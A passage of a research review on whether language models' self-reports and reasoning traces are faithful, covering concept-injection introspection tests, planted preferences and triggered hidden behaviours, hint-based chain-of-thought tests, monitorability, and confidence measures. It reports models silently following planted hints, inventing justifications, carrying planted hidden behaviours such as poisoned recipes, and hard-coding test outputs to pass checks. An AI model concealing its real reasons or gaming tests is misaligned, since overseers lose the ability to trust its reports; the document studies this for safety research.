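| Control | no | no | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| Concept injected | yes | yes | 10.9% | 35.8% |
| Prompt only | no | yes | 48.5% | 32.9% |

Gemma reported an injection over four times as often when only the prompt had influenced it as when the researchers had injected something. Without the last row, its results would look like a modest success with no false alarms. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern more clearly, but they also reported injections in prompt-only trials. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in any condition.

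This two-answer version is a little unfair to the models, because a model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about apples has no accurate answer available, and "injected thought" is not an absurd description of what happened. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version with a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B answered "injection" on 40.2% of injection trials and "prompt manipulation" on 37.6%, so it evidently could not tell which had occurred. It answered "injection" on only 17.3% of prompt-only trials, so its answers carried some information about the type of trial. But a model that responds only to the degree of oddness could produce the same difference if injections were odder than manipulated prompts.

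Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original design is not evidence of introspection, but they do not claim that these models lack it. They add that even a perfect score with all three options would leave the question open. A simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state is unusually large could detect injections reliably without representing the state as the model's own. For grading, whether a model confuses unusual states with injected ones matters more than whether it introspects, because a model that reports tampering whenever its state is unusual will give false reports in ordinary use, when unusual prompts produce such states.

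### Noticing without naming

Models also detect an injection more easily than they identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into the open models Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of usable replies but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for claiming an injection and 12.9% for naming the concept. Neither model claimed an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so their false-positive rates could still be as high as about 10% and 6%.

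If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept. Instead, 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words.

In three further experiments, Lederman and Mahowald tried to pull detection and naming apart:

- They put the concept word in the model's mouth earlier in the conversation, so that it acknowledged the instructions with "Bread." instead of "Ok." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4.
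- They stopped the injection before the reply began. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or late layers.
- They recorded when Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

They conclude that the model detects that something is wrong but not what it is, and that it later names the right concept because the injection keeps pushing it to talk about that concept. A grader should therefore score "I detect an injected thought" and "it is about bread" separately. Lindsey's 20% counts only replies that get both right, and he kept injecting throughout the reply, so the steering itself may have produced some of the correct names.

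*Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids that side effect by removing the injection before the model writes anything. According to Lederman and Mahowald, it still found stored information identifying which concept on a list had been injected. They accept the finding but reply that a trace of the injection can persist without the model recognising it.

Their own controls also show how much the setting matters. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to claim that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, injection led it to report feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It claimed to have injected thoughts itself more often than it made either of these claims, so some real sensitivity remains after these controls.

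Asking where an injection occurred, instead of whether one did, avoids the bias towards yes. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its hidden states at one of them, and asked which sentence they had altered. At the best setting the model was right 89.6% of the time, where guessing would score 11.1%. But a probe could locate the sentence with 37.2% accuracy before the network was trained. The injected vector was four times as long as a typical hidden state, and a disturbance of that size apparently leaves a trace that is easy to find. Success on this task may therefore be weak evidence that a model can report subtler facts about itself.

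### Changes that models fail to report

In the masked-introspection experiments, Ferrara targets individual components instead of whole concepts. Ferrara alters a single attention head (a unit that carries information between positions in the text), one learned feature, or the hidden state at one site, and then asks the model whether its computation changed. Each altered run has a matching sham run with the same questions and no alteration, so a model that always claims a change scores no better than chance.

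Reports from eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters distinguished real changes from shams no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs. Ferrara also checked that the test could detect success. A model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams, on directions absent from its training. In two of the models without this training, probes detected the change with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy.

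Ferrara concludes that the information is present but is lost before it reaches the report. In Qwen2.5-7B, some of it showed up in the stated confidence. The model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it was less confident when the change was real, and its confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. However, Rubin and colleagues' untrained network shows that a probe can find traces of an intervention even when the network knows nothing, so the model doesn't necessarily know everything a probe can decode from it.

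The null result also comes from much smaller models than those Lederman and Mahowald tested, and from different interventions. Training can apparently create the missing ability. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections of unfamiliar concepts, with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues exclude such models from their tests because the training may install a detector for this one task.

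### Planting a preference

Training can also plant a lasting disposition. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight w_i between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character always picks the option with the higher score:

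score = Σ_i w_i a_i

where a_i is the option's value on attribute i, after rescaling. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without ever showing the weights. They then inferred the weights each model had actually learned from 50 new choices per character, and asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
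|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports from the original, untrained model and learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported and learned weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row rules out common sense as an explanation. Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so nobody could guess the weights from what people usually prefer. The reports also came from conversations in which the model had made no choices, so it could not infer the weights from past choices.

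But Plunkett and colleagues graded the reports against weights inferred from the models' choices rather than the planted weights. The two differed, either because the models had not learned the planted weights exactly or because 50 choices were too few to measure them exactly. Planting the weights did rule out guesswork in this experiment.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the reports involve introspection. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an online essay, suggests that training may have changed the model's description of a character, and that the model may use this description both to make the choices and to answer questions about them. The essay compares this to predicting dialogue for Spider-Man, whose choices and stated values would match without any introspection. On this account, the reports could still be faithful, because they would tell a user what drives the choices,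 whether or not the same mechanism produces both the choices and the reports.

### Behaviours behind a trigger

Some planted behaviours appear only under rare conditions, and a model may not mention them when asked. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way to get models to report them. The researchers trained many copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make each copy describe its own behaviours. They hope the same adapter will work on a new model whose behaviours are unknown.

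Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested this on seven versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours. One replied in French whenever the prompt contained a rare marker, and another added a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. The adapter's rate of correct reports ranged from 1.00 to 0.00 across the versions. Where the rate was 0.00, more than 95% of its reports described the wrong behaviour. The researchers could tell that these fluent descriptions were false only because they knew what each version had learned.

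As an alternative, they train a separate adapter for each model. They compare the model's hidden states on its own training data with those on neutral prompts, and train the adapter to keep the difference active while the model describes itself. This method detected all seven behaviours and produced about half as many invented ones. But it needs the training data, which an auditor could simply read. Kutsyk and Zieliński answer that the reports also described broad misbehaviour that was not obvious from the data. Another concern is that the adapter changes the model under audit, so the self-report comes from a modified version.

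### A known cause, but which description?

Injected states may be unlike anything that arises in normal use, as Lindsey acknowledges. His results also depended on telling the model what to look for. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised Opus 4.1's rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

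Some evidence suggests that results from planted states carry over to natural ones. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found a moderate overlap between the components involved in reporting injected signals and those involved in reporting naturally arising ones. Preferences planted by training are less artificial than injected signals, since models normally acquire preferences that way. When Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report planted preferences, the models also got better at reporting preferences the researchers had not planted, with the correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. Hints planted in a prompt are even more natural, but they are visible in the text.

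A more basic difficulty is that knowing what caused a state does not settle how to describe it. A vector for tomatoes comes from the moment before a model starts talking about tomatoes. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that it might represent a thought about tomatoes, but might equally represent an intention to talk about them or an expectation that the user wants to hear about them. If it is an urge to talk about tomatoes, the model may claim to detect an injected thought about them just because that is the easiest way to bring them up. The essay compares this to pinching someone, asking whether they feel pain, and counting "ouch" as an answer.

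Lindsey tested a version of this objection by inviting the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected no injection. The model then didn't need to claim an injection to change the subject, but it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. This is evidence that the urge to change the subject doesn't fully explain the "yes", though it doesn't establish that the vector is a thought.

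For models that also process images, the score depends directly on how the experimenter describes the planted state. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) passes a model only if the model reports the injected concept as a thought, not as something visible in the picture. Such a report is correct about the picture but less certain to be correct about the model's state, because the injection may have put the model into much the same state as seeing the object would.

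Confidence raises the same problem. When Miao and Ungar raised a model's confidence ratings by steering, they knew which vector they had added, but not whether it made the model more confident or only made it state higher numbers. The higher ratings could be faithful only if the model had become more confident. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether the steered model also repeats its answers more consistently, or risks a penalty it would otherwise avoid.

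## The case for causal influence on the answer

A reason is supposed to be a cause, although knowing what caused a state is not enough to know what the state is. If a model writes in its reasoning trace that the answer is B because the reaction releases heat, a researcher can test this explanation by changing the question so that the reaction absorbs heat. If the model still answers B, the heat was probably not the reason. A token probability of 0.9 for B, or nine matching samples out of ten, would not show why the model chose B.

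Most research on reasoning traces therefore uses causal influence as the ground truth. Researchers can change a factor in the prompt, and if this affects the answer, the trace should mention that factor. They can also change a step in the trace, which should affect the answer if the model relied on that step.

### Adding a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased their prompts, for instance by making the same option the answer to every worked example. The models' answers followed the bias, but their traces gave other explanations without mentioning it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave hints to models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites acknowledgement rates from that study as low as 25% for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

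Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random and add a hint towards it, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks it is right.
3. Ask again, and keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Read the traces from those cases. A trace that acknowledges the hint counts as faithful and any other trace counts as unfaithful.

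Even when the researcher inserted the hint, a single switch to the hinted answer is weak evidence that the hint caused it. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) defines a hint's total effect as the difference between how often the model gives the hinted answer with the hint and how often it does so without it. A single pair of runs, one with the hint and one without, cannot measure that difference.

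Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, took problems that a model had got wrong, hinted at the right answer, and kept the traces where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. When they posed the same problems again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them in a single fresh attempt. Many of those "unfaithful" traces may therefore accurately describe a solution the model could have found without the hint. Other researchers remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but then any added text can change the answer when two options are almost equally probable. With four options, a switch to a random different option would reach the hinted one a third of the time.

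Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven recent models science questions that each model usually got right, with a wrong answer planted as a hint in the metadata around the question. To correct for chance, they took the rate at which a model silently followed the hint and subtracted the rate at which it chose the same option without the hint. The difference ranged from +0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to +0.38 for GPT-5.5.

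A low figure can mean that a model ignores hints or that it admits to using them, so Dhoot and colleagues also measured the two separately. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but concealed only an average share of them. GPT-5.5 concealed the largest share of the hints it followed.

They then replaced the planted answer with a rule the model had to work out. For most models, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it fell close to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but nearly always wrote that it was doing so. This supports Emmons and colleagues' argument that a model that needs its trace to decode a hint cannot leave the hint out of the trace. We cannot tell from this experiment whether the other models failed to decode the hints or declined to use them.

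### Cutting and corrupting steps

A hint test examines what a trace leaves out. To find out whether the model used what it did write, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, damaged the traces of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They did this in four ways:

- They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
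- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They had another model reword the trace.
- They replaced the whole trace with dots.

In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in one step of the reasoning. The model evidently used the altered step, because it then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. The options did not include 6%, and the model picked 4.67%.

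The model's reliance on the trace varied widely by task. The trace changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier science questions. Putting dots in place of the trace gave no gain in accuracy, so the model was not just benefiting from extra computation while it wrote. Rewording the trace made little difference, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing.

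On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues call the smaller model's reasoning more faithful, and suggest that a more capable model can often answer without written reasoning.

But someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can write out a correct derivation, and crossing out a line of it won't change their answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that a reasoning trace written after the answer was settled can still be faithful. They also had no separate access to the model's real reasoning, so they could not check their tests against it.

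Angdembay and colleagues compared a later version of the test with human judgements. For a trace of T steps and a final answer a, the score is

S = (1/T) Σ_i |P(a | trace) − P(a | trace without step i)|

S is meant to indicate faithfulness, and a higher S means that the answer depends more on the written steps. The human labels came from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which counts a trace as unfaithful if its steps rationalise a predetermined answer or have no real connection to the question or the answer. Against these labels, S had an AUROC of 0.349, clearly worse than chance. Among traces with correct answers, those that people judged faithful had an average S of 0.230, while rationalisations averaged 0.405.

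Angdembay and colleagues' explanation for the reversal is that a model that really solved the problem can solve it again with a step missing, so S is low, while a rationalisation depends on its wording to reach the answer, so S is high. This is plausible, but the human labels are a doubtful standard too. Annotators could not see inside the models, and 69% of the traces they marked unfaithful had wrong answers, so they may have been partly labelling bad reasoning rather than unfaithfulness.

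The reversal also appeared for unacknowledged hints, with AUROCs of 0.389 and 0.251 in two models. But the "genuine" traces in that comparison all came from problems the models had solved without help, where the explanation predicts low scores anyway.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested two ways of changing a reasoning step. They gave Qwen3-4B puzzles made of invented words, in which each written step named the result of one lookup. They then either changed the name in the text or left the text alone and replaced the hidden states at that position with those from a run where the step had a different result. An intervention counted as a success only if the final answer changed to the one the new result implied. Editing the text succeeded in 88.2% of cases and replacing the hidden states in 76.9%.

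Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the steps matter, but part of the gap may come from their own technique. The model needed the underlying fact in the prompt to answer, yet when they replaced that fact's hidden states, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time.

### Through the trace or around it

A hint can change a model's answer by changing the argument the model writes, or it can change the answer directly, with the argument playing no part. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the hint's effect occurs in each way.

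In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) altered questions, then gave the model each original question with the reasoning trace for its altered version. For example, they changed "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to a question about Neptune. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava used the same method for hints. They took the trace a model writes without the hint and the trace it writes with the hint, and placed each after both versions of the prompt. This gives four probabilities for the hinted answer. In an invented case they might be:

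| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The total effect of the hint is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. To get the direct effect, the researcher adds the hint to the prompt but keeps the original trace:

direct effect = 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15

For the indirect effect, the researcher leaves the hint out of the prompt and swaps in the trace that it produced:

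indirect effect = 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35

These add up to 0.50, which leaves 0.20 unexplained. That part of the effect appears only when the hint and the trace it produced are both present, so even with exact measurements the researcher would have to choose whether to credit it to the trace or to the direct route. The share of the hint's effect that passes through the trace is 79% if it is credited to the trace and 50% if it is credited to the direct route.

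In the real experiments, Zaman and Srivastava looked at traces that never mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero in all three of their smaller models on all three tasks. When the hint was an answer in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger. When black squares marked the correct option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question, the indirect effect was generally larger.

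They take the indirect effects as evidence that these traces were more than rationalisations written after the fact. The evidence would be stronger if the traces never stated their conclusions. Lanham and colleagues observe that a trace almost always gives the final answer in its last steps, so a model that receives a trace ending in B may just copy the B. An indirect effect shows that the text influenced the answer, but that influence could come from the last line rather than the argument.

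### Traces that fail one test and pass another

Zaman and Srivastava mainly criticize the hint test. In their three smaller models, at least 80% of the traces failed it for every combination of task and hint. They then ran two other tests on the traces that failed.

In one test, they replaced the trace with dots and counted the trace as passing if the answer changed. In many settings more than 20% of the traces passed, and the share reached 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. In the other test, they trained the model to unlearn the content of a single step, then checked whether the answer it gave without a trace had changed. A trace passed if this happened for at least one step. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test passed for every task and hint.

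The two alternatives support each other less than these figures suggest. The unlearning test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without its trace, which is close to the condition for failing the dots test. So a trace that passes the unlearning test contains knowledge that matters to the answer but that the model did not need to write down.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many traces leave out the hint for lack of space. If so, drawing more traces should eventually turn up one that mentions it. They drew 128 samples per question and, out of the n that switched to the hinted answer, counted the c that acknowledged the hint. The chance that at least one of k such traces acknowledges it is

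faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, the small models hardly improved at all.

This part of their argument doesn't work, because a model that is only occasionally faithful could also produce the steady rise. The measure cannot fall as k grows, and if every trace independently had a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, at least one in 16 would do so 89% of the time. A flat line would only mean that the chance is close to zero. The result does establish that Gemma can mention the professor, but a user normally sees one trace, not the best of 16.

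### Three readings of the same traces

The disagreements so far have come from using different references. A hint test measures the influence of the hint, and a corruption test measures the influence of the written steps. A trace can omit the hint and still contain steps that the model relied on, so it can correctly fail the first test and pass the second.

Researchers can also disagree about what a trace says. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, kept the reference fixed and varied only the reader. Twelve open models answered questions with five kinds of hint, and Young collected 10,276 traces in which the model had switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint:

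- A set of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces.
- The same patterns, followed by a vote of three language models on the traces that matched none, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The gaps are much larger for some hints than on average. The table compares the patterns-plus-vote method with Claude and includes Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

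| Hint | Patterns plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (someone's opinion) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model's supposed earlier answer) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical (improperly obtained information) | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader (the answer in grading code) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

For sycophancy hints, the two methods gave the same verdict on 56.5% of the traces. Given how often each one found acknowledgement, they would agree on about 53.7% by chance, so kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06. Of the 885 traces on which they disagreed, the patterns-plus-vote method passed 883 that Claude failed, and the other 2 were the reverse.

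In Young's example, a trace mentions that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and reports arriving at B as well. The trace passes the text-pattern check because it mentions the professor. Claude fails it because it presents the professor's view as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible and distinguishes mentioning a hint from depending on it.

If the ground truth is causal influence, dependence is the better criterion. Every trace in the collection came from a model that had changed its answer to the hinted one. If the professor's hint caused that change, a model that claims in its trace to have reached B independently is wrong about the cause, even though it mentions the professor. But some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, and in those cases the claim of independence could be true.

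The choice of reader also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the patterns-plus-vote method and seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods gave 94.8% and 74.8%. Chen and colleagues reported 39%, but they also used different prompts and a different version of the model.

This kind of disagreement is easier to reduce. Researchers can write down whether they are looking for mention or dependence and have people label a sample, which Young did not do. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge and found it poor. Only 36% of the traces it marked as acknowledging the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. They therefore repeated the dots and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words. The conclusions held, so the judge's misreadings do not explain why those tests disagreed with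 the hint test.

### Testing the metrics on edited models

If researchers knew a model's true reason for an answer, they could check which metric detects it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create such cases by editing the facts stored in models. One version of a model learns that Rihanna is a researcher and another learns that she is a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

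A metric's causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Guessing would give 0.50. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models, and no metric beat 0.50 on every task with both models. The metric that rewords the explanation was the most reliable, scoring significantly above chance in five of eight comparisons. The metric that replaces the explanation with dots scored 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen2.5-7B but 0.280 with Gemma-2-9B. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, no metric was significantly better than chance for either model.

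Metrics that only pass or fail an explanation did far worse, often scoring close to zero, partly because the scoring rule counts a tie as a failure. A pass-or-fail metric scores 0 on any pair where it passes both explanations or fails both, while a continuous metric almost never ties. When Zaman and Srivastava used changes in probability instead of changes of answer, the dots test's score rose from 0.008 to 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen.

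The true reasons are also less certain than the design assumes. In the main experiments, the edit was a false fact placed in the prompt, and the researchers constructed the explanations themselves. To check that an edit had worked, they tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the other one. In a task about analogies between capital cities, it did so less than half the time. A metric's low score on that task may therefore be due to failed edits rather than a flaw in the metric. Even so, the results give little support for using any of these metrics as ground truth without further checks.

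### Following the information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a definition that doesn't depend on a particular hint or edit. They call the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A, and require three things:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to 0.
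- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

They estimate the last two either by blocking the model's access to the prompt or the trace while it answers, or by calculating how sensitive the answer is to small changes at each position in the text.

To validate the estimates, they compared two models on cases where a hint had changed the answer. Judges found that 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces and 54.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's acknowledged the hint. The measures of sufficiency and sensitivity ranked Qwen higher, as expected, but the necessity measure based on blocking the trace ranked the models in the wrong order. This is a weak test, because a random ranking of two models would be right half the time. It also uses acknowledgement of hints as the standard, a practice that Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

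Their training experiments are more informative. The researchers trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model came to rely on the hint but rarely mentioned it. When they changed the training so that only the positions in the trace contributed directly to the weight updates, the model mentioned the hint much more often.

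In another experiment, models learned to pass visible software tests by storing the expected outputs in a table instead of repairing the code. The same change in training did not stop the cheating, but it made the cheating visible in the traces more often. The change also helped with wrong hints that were absent from training. The model followed these hints about as often as a model trained the ordinary way, but when it did, about 90% of its traces at least implicitly reflected the hint.

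### Omission and falsehood

Under Jia and colleagues' definition, a trace can be complete without mentioning a hint in the prompt. Angdembay and colleagues describe an algebra problem that Llama-3.1-8B answered with E. When given a hint towards B, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. Anyone who reads that derivation can predict the answer without seeing the prompt, so the trace is complete in the informational sense, even though it omits the hint that may have changed the answer.

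Zaman and Srivastava would call such a trace incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many layers and positions, so no readable text could list everything that contributed. They add that grading traces by whether they mention a hint could reward models for naming hints even if their other stated reasons are untrue.

But a hint takes only a few words to mention, so lack of room is a weak reason for leaving it out. The models that Jia and colleagues retrained had no difficulty including it. The hint is also an important detail if it is the reason the answer changed.

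A trace that derives B without mentioning the hint normally implies that the model answered B because of the derivation. If the model does not reach B when the hint is removed, that implication is false, even if every line of the algebra is correct. If it usually reaches B anyway, the hint made little difference and omitting it matters little. The researcher can tell which is the case by running the question repeatedly without the hint.

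*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses the term "pragmatic distortion" for cases in between, where an argument looks sound but stresses the points in favour of its conclusion and plays down those against it. Dhoot and colleagues saw something similar across training stages of OLMo-3. After an early stage, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the planted one, and wrote that it was giving in. After later preference training, it followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it tended to construct a justification for the planted answer and present it as its own insight.

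Some explanations that models give for their answers are false. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to list the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and inserted a sentence into the reasoning trace about avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans. The models usually left him out. When asked why, they gave reasons such as wanting to cover a range of fields. That cannot explain the omission, because Einstein appeared in over 99% of the lists without the inserted sentence.

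The three models' explanations included the inserted reason in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of cases. The rates rose to between 14.2% and 70.9% when the inserted reason was milder, such as a claim that propagandists had misused Einstein's name. In this experiment, the trace contained the real cause, but the later explanation often omitted it.

A single pass-or-fail grade cannot record these differences. Suppose an answer depends on a hint and three facts, so that changing any of the four would change it. One trace cites the three facts and omits the hint. Another cites the hint and three considerations that made no difference. The hint test passes the second trace and fails the first, even though the first names more of the causes and includes no irrelevant reasons. A doctor who wants to know which symptoms led to a diagnosis would learn more from the first trace, but an auditor checking for improper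 influence would need the second.

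## Do the references measure the same thing?

A reasoning trace can fail a hint test and pass a corruption test because the two tests detect different causes. It is harder to tell why measures of confidence differ. The composer model had a token probability of 0.62, seven matching samples out of ten and a probe score of 0.35. If these are noisy readings of one quantity, a researcher can average them or take more, but if they measure different quantities, the researcher has to decide which one "90% sure" was about. The researcher can find out which is the case by applying several measures to the same items and comparing the results.

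### Comparisons through an answer key

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of estimating confidence on eight open models with 7 to 46.7 billion parameters. The methods were trained probes, average token probability, stated confidence, the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a claim is true, and agreement among ten samples. In one task, the models judged statements such as "Victor Hugo was born in China". In another, each method predicted from a question alone whether the model would answer it correctly.

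The probes did best on both tasks. On the statements, they beat average token probability by about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means every true statement ranks above every false one. On the questions, most of the other methods did no better than chance. But as Mahaut and colleagues point out, only the probes had learned from labelled examples, and they had thousands. Also, no answer had been generated yet for the questions, so the token-probability method measured how predictable the question's words were rather than how probable an answer was.

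Mahaut and colleagues say in their introduction that nobody knows how well the methods' estimates align, but they compare each method with the answer key, not with the other methods. Two measures can do equally well against the answer key and still disagree. Suppose a model gives two right answers and two wrong ones, and both measures score the wrong ones 0.6 and 0.2. One measure scores the right answers 0.9 and 0.4, and the other scores them 0.4 and 0.9. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but they disagree about which right answer the model was more sure of.

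Later comparisons also help with catching errors but don't show whether two measures would give a self-report the same grade. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, tested more than ten methods on traces from six open reasoning models. The best method for ranking right answers above wrong ones had an AUROC of 0.672, and a different method had the lowest calibration error, 0.148. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that no family of measures is best at both ranking and calibration.

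### Three estimates of the same reasoning

Gani and colleagues come closer to answering that question. They studied seven models on five datasets and graded the decisiveness of each step in a trace against up to three estimates of internal confidence.

Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, designed the hidden-state-based estimate, known as RCC, to predict whether a long answer is correct. It compares the hidden states of each step with those of the step before, keeps the tokens that match closely, and averages their probabilities. This gives a local confidence q_i for step i. A running average then carries earlier doubt forward:

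p_1 = q_1

p_i = δ q_i + (1 − δ) p_(i−1)

Gani and colleagues set δ to 0.4, so three steps with local confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 have RCC values of 0.90, 0.74 and 0.80. RCC is an average of token probabilities, and the hidden states only determine which tokens it includes. Gani and colleagues call it a probe, but they don't train it to read a property from the hidden states.

The token-based estimate, DeepConf, comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, who use it to discard weak traces before taking a majority vote. For the token at position t, it is

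C_t = −(1/k) Σ_j log P_t(j)

where P_t(j) is the probability of the j-th most likely token and the sum runs over the top k. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very negative logarithms, so C_t is high. Gani and colleagues used k = 5, averaged C_t over the tokens in a step, divided by 8 and capped the result at 1.

For the sampling-based estimate, they developed prefix-conditioned sampling, because two traces for the same question rarely have matching steps and so whole reruns can't be compared step by step. The model receives the question and the trace up to a certain step, then writes ten continuations of up to 200 tokens. A small judge model decides whether each continuation is consistent with the original step, and the confidence is the share judged consistent. To save computation, they tested at most 20 steps per trace.

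They report all three estimates together for only two models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. QwQ's averages with an ordinary prompt were:

| Dataset | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.753 | 0.885 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 0.676 | 0.859 | 0.668 | 0.699 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 0.545 | 0.820 | 0.607 | 0.700 |
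| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 0.624 | 0.766 | 0.737 | 0.809 |
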